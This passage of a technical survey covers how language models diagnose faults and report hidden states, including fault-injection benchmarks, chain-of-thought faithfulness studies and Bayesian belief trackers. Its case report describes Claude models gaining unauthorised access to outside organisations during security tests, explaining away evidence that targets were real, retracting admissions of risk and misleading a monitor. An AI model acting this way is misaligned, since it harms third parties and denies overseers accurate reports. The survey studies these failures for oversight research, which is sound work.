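The agent found a usable chain for 120 of the 130 wrong answers. Two site reliability engineers, whose job is to keep such services running, judged a sample of 30. Both worked at the authors' company but did not write the paper. When items that someone was unsure about are excluded, one engineer agreed with the agent on 89% and the other on 96%, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.92. The engineers agreed with each other on 85%, with a kappa of 0.63. With so few items, these differences mean little, but the agent's labels don't look unusual compared with the engineers' labels.

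The engineers also knew the correct answers, so their agreement doesn't establish how much the evidence showed. Before the inspection, the vibration alarm supported only a 31% probability of a fault, though with hindsight it is easy to trace the alarm to a worn bearing. Gopal and Krishnan make the same point about their audit and treat the share of ambiguous cases as a lower bound. Some of the 120 "misread" answers may have been reasonable guesses from evidence that fitted several causes.

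One case is hard to excuse in this way. The true cause was a heavy load of file reads in the shop's shipping service. The model found the shipping service, placed its trouble at the right time and noted "very large fs reads" (file system reads). It then dismissed the service as a later side effect and blamed the checkout service. In the data, shipping had 2,410 megabytes of reads and checkout had 15.5, a 155-fold difference. But the model had written down the number only for checkout, and it couldn't weigh that number against the phrase it had written for shipping.

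In a second run, the model also had written rules for recognising faults, one of which set a threshold in megabytes. This time it recorded the shipping figures and rejected the checkout service. The rules were developed on windows from the same deployment, so the run illustrates the mistake but doesn't prove that the rules would help elsewhere.

The model dismissed shipping because the prompt told it to prefer the component whose trouble began first. This rule could mislead because the benchmark's faults were injected a median of 26.6 minutes apart, less than the half-hour window, so the first abnormal readings in a window could be left over from the previous fault. On a second deployment, deleting the rule raised the number of faults with full marks from 11 to 19 out of 78 and cut the median error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. This result comes from a single run and is reported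 as descriptive.

A verdict of "no grounded chain" is ambiguous because the model may not have received the evidence it needed. In one such case, the shop's cart service was losing and resending network packets. The extraction program produced 253 abnormal readings for that service, but none showed resending, and the model diagnosed a disk problem on another machine. The extraction thresholds may have removed the useful signal before the data reached the model.

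GPT-5.2 and the other models in these studies are older than the flagship models of autumn 2026, which may do better, though some kinds of failure may remain. Gopal and Krishnan cite Kim and colleagues, who ran the full OpenRCA benchmark with five models and found that the most common failures persisted from weaker to stronger models.

### Scoring an answer and its reason

A monitoring system can also turn its diagnosis into a command for a machine. Xia (2026) studies such systems in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. A digital twin is a software representation that stays synchronised with physical equipment. It gives the language model sensor readings, machine states and functions for operating the equipment. Xia evaluates both the correctness of the systems' output and the plausibility of their reasoning.

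These criteria need separate scores. In an invented example, a sensor shows that a workpiece has reached the end of conveyor 1, and the model stops conveyor 2, explaining that this will keep the workpiece from falling. Preventing a fall is a good reason to stop a belt, so a rater could give the explanation a decent score even though the model stopped the wrong belt and the workpiece is about to fall.

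As with the graded explanations of pump faults, a plausibility score helps catch errors only if wrong commands tend to score lower. A developer can check this only by scoring correctness independently. Averaging the two scores would hide any difference between them and let good explanations offset dangerous commands.

Some reports are too vague to score for correctness. Gopal and Krishnan also ran GALA, a diagnosis system by Tian and colleagues that writes an incident report. A typical report listed four services in order of priority and attributed general problems to them, such as "resource saturation". None of these problems was on the benchmark's list of causes, and the report gave no start time. An engineer could probably have found something in it that seemed to fit whatever had happened.

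### Known answers and live operation

When every case has a known answer, researchers can measure how often a model gives a particular diagnosis when it is true and when it is false. They can also test six models on the same fault, or repeat the test without the metrics. A company can't repeat a real outage, and a restart that fixes the service can destroy evidence of the cause. Even a published incident report contains only what its authors chose to disclose, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own reference answers.

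But a benchmark can leave out part of the problem. Riddell's models were told that a single fault had occurred, and OpenRCA supplies both the right half-hour and the number of causes, so "nothing is wrong" was never a correct answer. In the pump example, a model tested only on the 80 alarms from faulty bearings, and never on the 180 from healthy ones, would get a perfect score by blaming the bearing every time.

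The mix of faults also differs. Riddell and colleagues balanced their MicroSS faults so that no kind dominated, and 26% of them involved high memory use. Suppose a model reports a memory fault in 60% of the cases where there is one and in 10% of the others. On that benchmark, its reports of memory faults would be right 68% of the time. In a service where memory causes only 5% of failures, the same reports would be right 24% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 6 in both cases, but an operator needs to know the share of local failures caused by memory to turn it into a probability.

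Live operation can supply that rate, along with faults that nobody thought to inject. It also shows how a model handles messier evidence. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on language models and logs, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) note that incidents unfold under time pressure, that messages from many services arrive mixed together, and that the most informative messages are often rare. Engineers usually compare logs with metrics, past incidents and the code, and they can run a new test when two explanations fit. A model's wrong first guess might delay them by a minute or send them to the wrong system for an hour, and a benchmark with fixed inputs can't measure that difference.

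## A case report: when the monitored system is a language model

Researchers who inject a fault into a test service know the right diagnosis, but nobody knows for certain why a language model did something when it is the system being monitored. Developers ask why when an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, has caused harm, because the remedy depends on the answer. They can correct what the model is told if it misunderstood its surroundings, but they need to change its training if it had good evidence of the harm and carried on.

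The state in this case is whatever inside the model led to the action. Developers can observe the model's inputs, activations, chain of thought and actions. The model generates the chain of thought token by token like any other text, so it is a narrative about a hidden state, even though it is in the first person and often reads like a record of a decision. Unlike a report about a pump, it can also change the system it describes. The model's later output depends on it, so a sentence that misdescribes the last decision can still influence the next one.

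### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In early tests of faithfulness, researchers changed something in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples. In one version, the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

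In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints to the questions and kept the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

At such rates, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect, while a mention can be much stronger evidence that it did. Suppose a hint determines half of a model's answers, and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never in the others. A reader who finds no mention should lower the probability that the hint was responsible from 50% to only 43%, but a reader who finds one should raise it to 100%.

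### A verdict that follows the answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve open models and asked whether a model's verdict on a piece of evidence controls what it does with the evidence. Unlike the two studies above, they looked inside some of the models.

One of their tasks was a logic puzzle in which the solver sets a list of variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The researchers gave the model proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. In some trials the model judged the proposal, and in others it had to solve the puzzle with the proposal in front of it.

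When judging bad proposals with room to work through the conditions, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When solving the puzzle, all twelve adopted bad proposals 93 to 100% of the time. Qwen3-32B adopted every bad proposal when solving, even though it rejected all of them when judging.

The solvers may not have checked. In related science problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working, out of 4,096 available. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, and it adopted wrong answers in 45% of cases when it wrote little and 21% when it wrote a lot. Weak solvers also had few better answers of their own. Still, a model that correctly criticises a sensor reading in one call may well rely on the same reading in the next.

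Kawada and Kellis then looked for the decision inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They gave it 60 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong answer from an outside source. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. The model adopted the wrong answer in 28 of the 60 problems, an acceptance rate of 0.467.

The experiment replaced part of the model's internal state with the matching part from a run that did not adopt the shown answer. To choose the parts, the researchers used a tool called the J-lens. From ordinary web text, it estimates which direction in the activations makes each word more likely to appear in the output, now or later. In each of the layers they studied, they approximated the state h with up to 25 of these word directions. Calling the approximation P(h), they could write

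h = P(h) + (h − P(h))

P(h) is the reportable part of h, which turns readily into words, and h − P(h) is the rest. They swapped each part separately, then both together.

| Part swapped | Adopted the wrong answer shown | Gave the right answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3 | 29 |
| Whole state | 0 | 28 | 32 |
| Reportable part | 28 | 3 | 29 |
| The rest | 0 | 28 | 32 |
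| Random part of the same size | 28 | 3 | 29 |

Swapping the reportable part changed nothing, while swapping the rest took acceptance to zero, just as swapping everything did.

The researchers also asked the model for its opinion of the shown answer. Before answering the problem, the model called the shown answer correct in 58 of 60 cases, whichever part they had swapped, so this opinion didn't predict whether it would adopt the answer. Its opinion after answering matched its decision and added no information beyond the answer itself. It called the shown answer correct 29 times without a swap, and never after the swaps that had stopped it from adopting any shown answers.

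Replacing the reportable part may have made no difference because the change was too small, since replacing 25 random directions out of thousands made no difference either. The result was the same with as few as 5 directions and as many as 200, which is still a small share. The split also depends on the tool used to make it. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, the 25 largest features in each layer carried 75% of the effect. At least one readable description of the state therefore captured much of the decision.

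In Qwen3-8B, swapping the reportable part again changed nothing, but the other swaps had smaller effects. Swapping the whole state lowered acceptance from 0.417 to 0.217, and swapping the rest lowered it to 0.250. Both models are small, and the problems were synthetic arithmetic. The experiment shows that a model's stated verdict can be separate from the process that decides its answer, but not how often this happens in larger models in practical use.

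Another of their results matters for any claim about a model's inner state, because it shows that activations can contain information the model doesn't use. Some wrong answers have the right last digit, which lets them pass a quick check. A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a shown answer had this property, scoring 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 for shuffled labels. But pushing the activations in the corresponding direction changed only Gemma's decisions, even though Llama's activations contained the information at least as clearly.

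### What Anthropic concluded in July and in September

Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement about real events in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

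In its July post, Anthropic attributed much of the models' behaviour to their beliefs. The models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation in their reasoning, so Anthropic wrote that they believed this, "arguably reasonably". On that basis, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The explanation was plausible because the prompts gave the models a reason to expect a simulation, and security tests often contain realistic details.

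Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the inference. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased, meaning they had read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on.

This correction is narrower than "the models knew". Anthropic found no evidence that Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried it most, was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also acknowledges that its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They could, however, test whether a model's stated belief followed the evidence and whether its actions followed the stated belief.

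### The same outputs, one at a time

To test the first link, the researchers showed each tool output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

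Some of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies hadn't read the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which was also evidence. They also answered a direct question, whereas the 1% figure covers what the model volunteered. A model that began with a 1% probability of being on the real internet would be right to call the first realistic output simulated.

But if each output is twice as probable from a real system as from a simulated one, and the outputs are independent, ten of them multiply the odds that the system is real by 1,024. Odds of 1/99 would rise to about 10, which is a probability of 91%. The outputs in this case weren't independent, because a simulation good enough to copy one website could probably copy another, so nobody can calculate how confident the model should have been. The outputs should still have made it more confident that the system was real.

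The model's answers moved the other way. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to a harmful plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and later to almost zero.

Then, after the software summarized the transcript for the second time, the figure jumped to about 40%. A summary can't add evidence about the internet, so the jump suggests that the answers depended on how the transcript described events as well as on the events themselves.

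A second model, an unreleased one that Anthropic used for research, had spent longer testing whether its surroundings were real. In its reasoning, it labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone labelled 66% as real. When the researchers replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays, so the original conclusion was repeatable.

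Later, the researchers told this model that it had been explaining away the evidence for "real" and asked whether that was biased. It at least partly agreed in every sample. This is somewhat informative because models don't always agree with a leading question. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked right after a key step in its own transcript.

### Changing the evidence and watching the actions

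The researchers tested the second link by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, editing the evidence and letting the model continue many times. The table shows what happened just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan.

| Evidence in the transcript | Reasoning stated that the target might be real | Went on to act outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | About 11% | About 45% |
| Edited to look more real | 88% | About 45% |
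| Edited to look more simulated | Almost never | About 45% |

The evidence changed what the model wrote but hardly affected what it did. If the model's belief about its surroundings had guided its actions, the last column should have varied with the middle one.

A model that stops only when it is nearly certain of doing harm would also produce this table, because thinking the system "might be real" would not be enough to stop it. Its reasoning could then accurately describe a reckless policy. Another result fits this reading. When the researchers added a line stating explicitly that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

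The follow-up answers are harder to reconcile with an honest account. The model once put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, given that figure, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, though it had learned nothing new about the target. In 56% of such exchanges, it withdrew its admission and insisted that the surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

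The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, in 27% of answers compared with 13% normally. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but the audience should make no difference, because whether a server is real doesn't depend on who reads the answer.

A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave an account that was better supported. It called its target a real company in 89% of answers and claimed to have permission in 75%. If this account described what was guiding the model, evidence about permission should have affected its behaviour more than further evidence that the company was real.

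The researchers found what the model's account had predicted. With nothing edited, the model went on to act against the target in about 69% of continuations. A record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. That successful prediction is better evidence for the account than how reasonable it sounds, but the account was still fragile. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

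The replays also made the most encouraging event in the July post less encouraging. The unreleased research model had recognised a real company and stopped on its own, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The model stopped every time the researchers began its reasoning at that moment with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. This shows that a chain of thought can steer actions whether or not it is true. It doesn't show that the model's own reasoning had been faithful, because the researchers supplied those statements.

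### Looking for belief in the activations

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, mainly with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the surroundings were real, though the nearby text contained no such signal. With a second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, Anthropic found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often where the model was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a comparison set).

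The autoencoder's paragraph is itself a narrative about a hidden state, and Anthropic warns that these tools can make things up. Even an accurate description might not explain the behaviour, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use, as with Llama's last digits.

Some of the autoencoder's descriptions may also reflect only the visible text. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any harm (4%), it repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, which could itself be described that way.

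In the research model, the researchers found the signal in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not act against a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. If this second group was only the 15 other answers from that test, finding none would be unsurprising, because at a rate of 10 in 210, 15 answers would contain no signal about half the time. Anthropic calls the evidence from these tools weak, which seems right.

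### How far the assessment can be trusted

The four incidents involved seven runs, only one of which was by Mythos 5. Resampling a transcript hundreds of times from one point gives precise evidence of how the model behaves from there, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

A separate incident supports the same conclusion. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports on a joint review by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged the risk of harm and proceeded anyway, even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. This is worse than the behaviour in Anthropic's replays, where a plain statement of the facts was enough to stop the original plan.

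Language models graded most of the text. The researchers read the outputs that the graders flagged but could not check everything, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than single rates. The rise from 11% to 88% after the evidence changed is therefore more reliable than the 1% figure for what the model volunteered. An overly strict grader would lower both the 11% and the 88%, but it might account for some of the gap between 1% and 79%.

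Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it, and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The company writes that it still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It has more doubts about resampling and interpretability tools, which depend heavily on the details of their setup. This preference sounds odd because the document corrects an error caused by trusting a chain of thought, and the assessment also found that the model's reasoning had misled one of the company's monitoring programs.

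The position is easier to defend for admissions than for denials. Early in the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real. That is good evidence that the model had considered this possibility, since it would be unlikely to write the sentence otherwise. "This is a simulation" is much weaker evidence of belief, even when the method is familiar, because the model might write it either to report a conclusion or to justify its next step.

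Newer models look better on these measures. When the researchers placed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the old transcripts and asked, both models admitted bias nearly every time. They were commenting on another model's actions, though, which may be easier than admitting a fault of their own. In simulated tests designed to provoke biased reasoning, Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6 on a grader's scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5.

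In one set of simulated tests, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. Perhaps they acted because they believed this, or perhaps they were already inclined to act and produced the statement as an excuse. Simulated tests can't fully settle which explanation is right, because the statement is true in either case.

### Training a separate honest report

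If a model's usual text serves too many purposes to be a reliable account, a developer can ask the model for a second text whose only purpose is to give one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this. After the model answers a user, it receives a system message requesting a report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

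During training, another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. Reporting a broken rule therefore raises the confession's score without lowering the answer's reward. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then reported in the confession that it had failed.

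Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so what it implies about a clean confession depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in half of its responses, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, compared with about 44% if it did so in only a tenth.

To test the effect of poor scoring, OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The answers seemed to improve by the weak judge's standard but got worse by a stronger judge's. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a judge. Confessions also worked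 when the model had answered without any chain of thought.

OpenAI presents this as a small-scale proof of concept. A confession reports misbehaviour without preventing it, and the judge usually has no independent record of what the model did. The company attributes most of the missed violations to real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

Confusion of that kind would be a serious limit in a case like Anthropic's, because nobody can check what Mythos 5 believed about the internet the way they can count the words in a sentence. If its context had already biased its reading of the evidence, a model trained to report honestly could still describe its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5's private notes give a rough idea of the effect of removing the audience alone. Its admissions doubled, but 73% of the answers still acknowledged no possible harm. Anthropic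 doesn't describe any confession training for that model, so private notes and confession training remain untested together.

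## Computing the state outside the text generator

OpenAI's confessions still rely on a language model to report a hidden state in its own words. When the monitored system is a pump or a cloud service, a separate program can compute the state estimate, and the language model only has to describe it.

In this design, the observations go to an estimator, an ordinary program that holds the current probabilities and updates them whenever a reading arrives. The estimator copies the probabilities into the language model's prompt, and the model writes its report. Nothing in the report goes back to the estimator. If the report attributes the current state to last month's high-load running, that sentence may mislead a reader, but it won't change how the estimator treats the next reading.

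### The belief update

Chattopadhayay and Halder call the state estimate a belief and update it with the standard rule:

b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ Z(o_{t+1} | s′, a_t) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a_t) × b_t(s)

- b_t(s) is the earlier belief, the probability that the system was in state s at time t.
- a_t is the last action anyone took, such as greasing the bearing or simply waiting.
- T(s′ | s, a_t) is the transition probability, the chance that the system moves from state s to state s′ after that action.
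- Σ_s adds up the contributions of all the earlier states, which gives the probability of s′ before the new reading counts.
- Z(o_{t+1} | s′, a_t) is the probability of the new observation o_{t+1} if the system is now in state s′.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The program divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the pump's condition can't change between readings. Each state then leads only to itself, so the sum leaves the earlier belief unchanged. After the alarm, the belief is 4/13 faulty (31%) and 9/13 healthy. The second reading is quiet, which has a probability of 0.2 if the bearing is faulty and 0.8 if it is healthy.

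Faulty: 0.2 × 4/13 = 0.8/13

Healthy: 0.8 × 9/13 = 7.2/13

The total is 8/13, so the probability of a fault is 0.8/8, or 10%. The quiet reading has exactly cancelled the alarm. The calculation doesn't use the paragraph about the outer race, so the answer is 10% whatever the model wrote after the alarm. A language model working from a transcript would still have that paragraph in its input when the quiet reading arrived.

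The sum over earlier states accounts for bearing wear. Suppose a healthy bearing has a 5% chance of becoming faulty between readings, and a faulty one stays faulty. After ten quiet readings, an estimator that ignored wear would put the probability of a fault at about one in nine million. If the bearing then failed and the alarm sounded twice, the estimate would still be below one in 500,000. With wear included, the probability levels off at about 1.8% during the quiet period, and two alarms raise it to 59%.

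The estimator can also use its belief to predict the next reading. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses the same definition of belief for systems without actions, and notes that the best prediction needs only the belief and each state's output probabilities. If the pump's condition doesn't change, the chance of a second alarm right after the first is 4/13 × 0.8 + 9/13 × 0.2, or 38%. The estimator can therefore discard old readings without losing information about the pump's future, provided its transition and reading probabilities are correct.

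### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, a Python program of fewer than 400 lines, applies this rule for a language model that chooses actions. Before the program starts, someone must supply the list of states, their starting probabilities, and tables of the values of T and Z. Each round then has four stages.

1. The engine updates the belief from the last action and the new observation. If the tables give the observation zero probability in every state, no update is possible, so the engine applies a fixed substitute rule and flags the event for an operator. Either the tables are wrong or the sensor has produced something that isn't on its list.
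2. The engine turns the belief into text, a step called serialisation. In the simplest format, each state gets a line with its probability to four decimal places, below a fixed header that names the states, actions and rewards. This text goes into a fresh prompt, without the earlier readings or anything the model wrote in earlier rounds.
3. A parser looks for a line consisting of the word "ACTION" and the exact name of a permitted action. The model may write out its reasoning first, but the parser ignores it.
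4. If the line is missing or malformed, the program asks once more at temperature zero, the setting that makes the model's choice of tokens least random. If that fails too, the program takes a default action, such as waiting, and logs the failure.

The model can affect the belief only through the action it chooses. It can request another reading, but it can't control how much that reading changes the belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that two histories with the same belief lead to the same action probabilities. Models working from a transcript don't guarantee this consistency. The proof requires the prompt to contain the belief and nothing else from the history. It doesn't show that the model will choose good actions.

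In this system, the model's only lasting output is the name of an action. A monitoring system would have to accept prose at the third stage, and a model that received "faulty: 0.3077" could still write that lubricant breakdown had damaged the outer race. That explanation wouldn't affect the next estimate, but it could mislead the reader, so the system would also need checks on the finished text.

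### Two tests of the engine

In the paper's abstract, Chattopadhayay and Halder claim improvements in both test environments, supported by ten ablations (tests that remove or change one part of the system) and a replication on an open model. Because of their budget, they compared the engine with only two of the six planned alternatives, ran only three of the ten ablations, and did not run the open model. All the results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

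One alternative gave the model only the latest reading. The other, a text tracker, had the model write its belief in words and passed those words to the next round.

The first environment was a standard game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Each method played 40 games.

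| | Latest reading only | Belief in words | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 32 | 32 | 38 |
| Average number of times it listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average score (later points count slightly less) | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |

After one hint, opening the more likely door has an expected score of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again, which loses one point, is better. Opening is better only when the probability of treasure is above 90%, and a second matching hint raises it to 97%. Both alternatives opened a door after the first hint in every game, while the model with the engine usually listened again.

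The result is encouraging but less secure than the paper suggests. The paper states that only the engine's 95% confidence interval for the score excludes zero, but the printed interval, −4.4 to 8.2, includes it. In a separate run of 25 games, the same set-up won 21 (84%) and averaged −9.2 points.

The comparison also gave the engine more information. Its probabilities reflected the 85% accuracy of the hints, but the printed prompts for the other two methods omitted that figure. Without it, a model can't work out that it needs another hint. The engine's advantage may have come from having the right likelihoods, and the text tracker might have done as well if its prompt had included them. The test also didn't show whether a written belief gets worse as evidence accumulates, because the tracker never took a second reading.

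In the second environment, a simulated security test, the model scanned and attacked six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, giving 2⁶ = 64 possible states. A scan flagged 85% of vulnerable computers and 10% of secure ones. The text tracker averaged the highest score, 7.9 points, against −2.8 for the engine and −5.4 for the model with only the latest reading, but the confidence intervals overlapped too much to rank the three.

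The engine also had the worst average Brier score there, at 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the latest-reading method and 0.78 for the text tracker. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The engine can score poorly even though its arithmetic is exact, because each model chose its own scans and the engine could use only the readings it got.

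Chattopadhayay and Halder emphasise consistency instead. In 24 pairs of histories with the same belief, the text tracker's choices differed more within each pair than the engine's did. But the method that used only the latest reading was at least as consistent as the engine, so consistency alone doesn't show that a system uses its evidence well.

The ablations confirm that the engine needs its observations. Without them, the belief in the tiger game stayed at 50%, and 23 of 25 games ran out of time with the model still listening. Removing the transition step made little difference in either environment, because the hidden state didn't change while the model gathered evidence. The tests therefore don't cover states that do change during that time, such as bearing wear. Chattopadhayay and Halder also did not run an ablation that gave the model the same probabilities in prose instead of a table.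 Its result would bear directly on how a monitoring report should present them.

### A language model as the sensor

The engine's observations were already simple codes, such as "tiger on the left". Much of what people know about a machine or a service is in notes and messages, which don't fit directly into a probability table. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, put the language model at the input instead, as a sensor that turns text into a small set of answers.

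Suppose a company wants to know whether a customer's problem has been solved. An engineer writes a few fixed questions, such as whether the customer understood the proposed solution, instead of asking the model for a verdict and a reason. The software restricts the model to permitted answers. A Bayesian engine then combines these answers with the starting probabilities, using the same rule as for the pump with a fixed condition. Four yes/no questions reduce a conversation of any length to one of 16 patterns. Jain and Krishnamurthy argue that this is easier to inspect than written reasons, which would be tedious to interpret across millions of texts.

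The paper illustrates the method with news about Apple from March to August 2020. It uses LLaMA-3 to answer 16 yes/no questions about each article, such as whether the article expressed optimism about the market, and compares the answers with changes in the share price. The example shows what the extracted answers look like, but it doesn't test whether probabilities computed from them would have predicted an upturn.

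A few well-chosen questions may give better probabilities than a long list, because answers about the same text tend to be correlated. A technician's note that mentions grinding will often mention heat too. If the engine multiplies the likelihood ratios for both as though they were independent, it counts much of the evidence twice. A table with a probability for every combination of answers avoids this, but 16 yes-or-no questions have 65,536 combinations, far more than the number of past cases most maintenance departments have.

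The same method can monitor a language model. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) describes an estimator with two hidden states that updates the probability that a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. In one version, the estimator's observations come from code that searches the text so far for signs of calculation, correction, uncertainty or a final answer. The estimator weights each sign by how often it appeared in successful and failed reasoning on separate questions. A sentence such as "this is certainly right" therefore raises the probability only to the extent that such language was more common in successful reasoning.

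A chain of systems can still fail when each one keeps its estimate separate from its narrative. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove, under their model's assumptions, that when each agent sees earlier agents' decisions but not all of their observations, the agents eventually make the same decision regardless of their own evidence, and that decision can be wrong. A monitoring program can reduce this risk by passing on its 31% estimate and the reading behind it, rather than only "bearing faulty", so that the next program can combine both with its own data.

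### State records that the model writes

Other systems have a language model maintain the state in a structured format. *Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model with two prompts to control a robot arm. With one prompt, the model read a record of the world and wrote code to carry out a request. With the other, it updated the record after each action. The record was in JSON, a text format of labels and values that programs can read easily.

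In one simulated task, the robot had to track which blocks were dirty without being able to see the dirt. A clean block became dirty when it touched a dirty one. Statler keeps a written record, which helped the model handle requests that depended on earlier events. Statler's code was correct in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 1 of 20 for a similar system without the record.

But the model alone determined what went into the record. Yoneda and colleagues report that the model sometimes invented whether a block was clean or dirty when nobody had described its condition. The record held one value for each block and no probability, so an invented "clean" looked the same as one a user had supplied, and the model used it to write its next piece of code.

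*STEP* (Gramopadhye, Baskaran et al., 2026) used the same idea to plan how simulated robot arms would assemble five wooden blocks. GPT-4o looked at an image of the workbench and recorded four properties of each block, such as its location and orientation, making 20 entries in all. It then planned the remaining actions and predicted the entries after each one. Ordinary code counted how many entries differed from the goal and ended the plan where the count was lowest.

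When the assembly was half finished, 84.6% of the actions in STEP's plans were executable, compared with 65.5% for plans made without a state record. The resulting structures were also somewhat closer to the goal. The code counted differences correctly, but the model's record of the current workbench, which the code relied on, was wrong in 3.1 of the 20 entries on average, and in 4.9 when the assembly was nearly complete.

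Knowing the current state may not have been the main source of the gain. Plans that started from a perfect record were only slightly more executable than the others (86.4% versus 84.4%). STEP's plans were also about three actions shorter, so they had fewer chances to include an impossible step. And when a plan made without a record was ambiguous, Gramopadhye and colleagues picked one of its possible outcomes at random.

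| System | What computes the state | Form of the estimate | Can the model's text change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | Bayesian filter | Probability of every state | Only by choosing the next action |
| Language model as sensor | Bayesian engine | Probability of every state | Only through answers to fixed questions |
| Statler | Language model | One value per property | Yes |
| STEP | Language model, with code to measure distance from the goal | One value per property | Yes |

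The first two systems separate the estimate from the text. Statler and STEP make the text tidier, which helps the next model or program use it, but the model still generates "dirty" in a JSON record the same way it would in a sentence. The phone software by Bishop and colleagues also doesn't separate the two, since it keeps its estimates in ordinary sentences.

### Wrong tables and missing states

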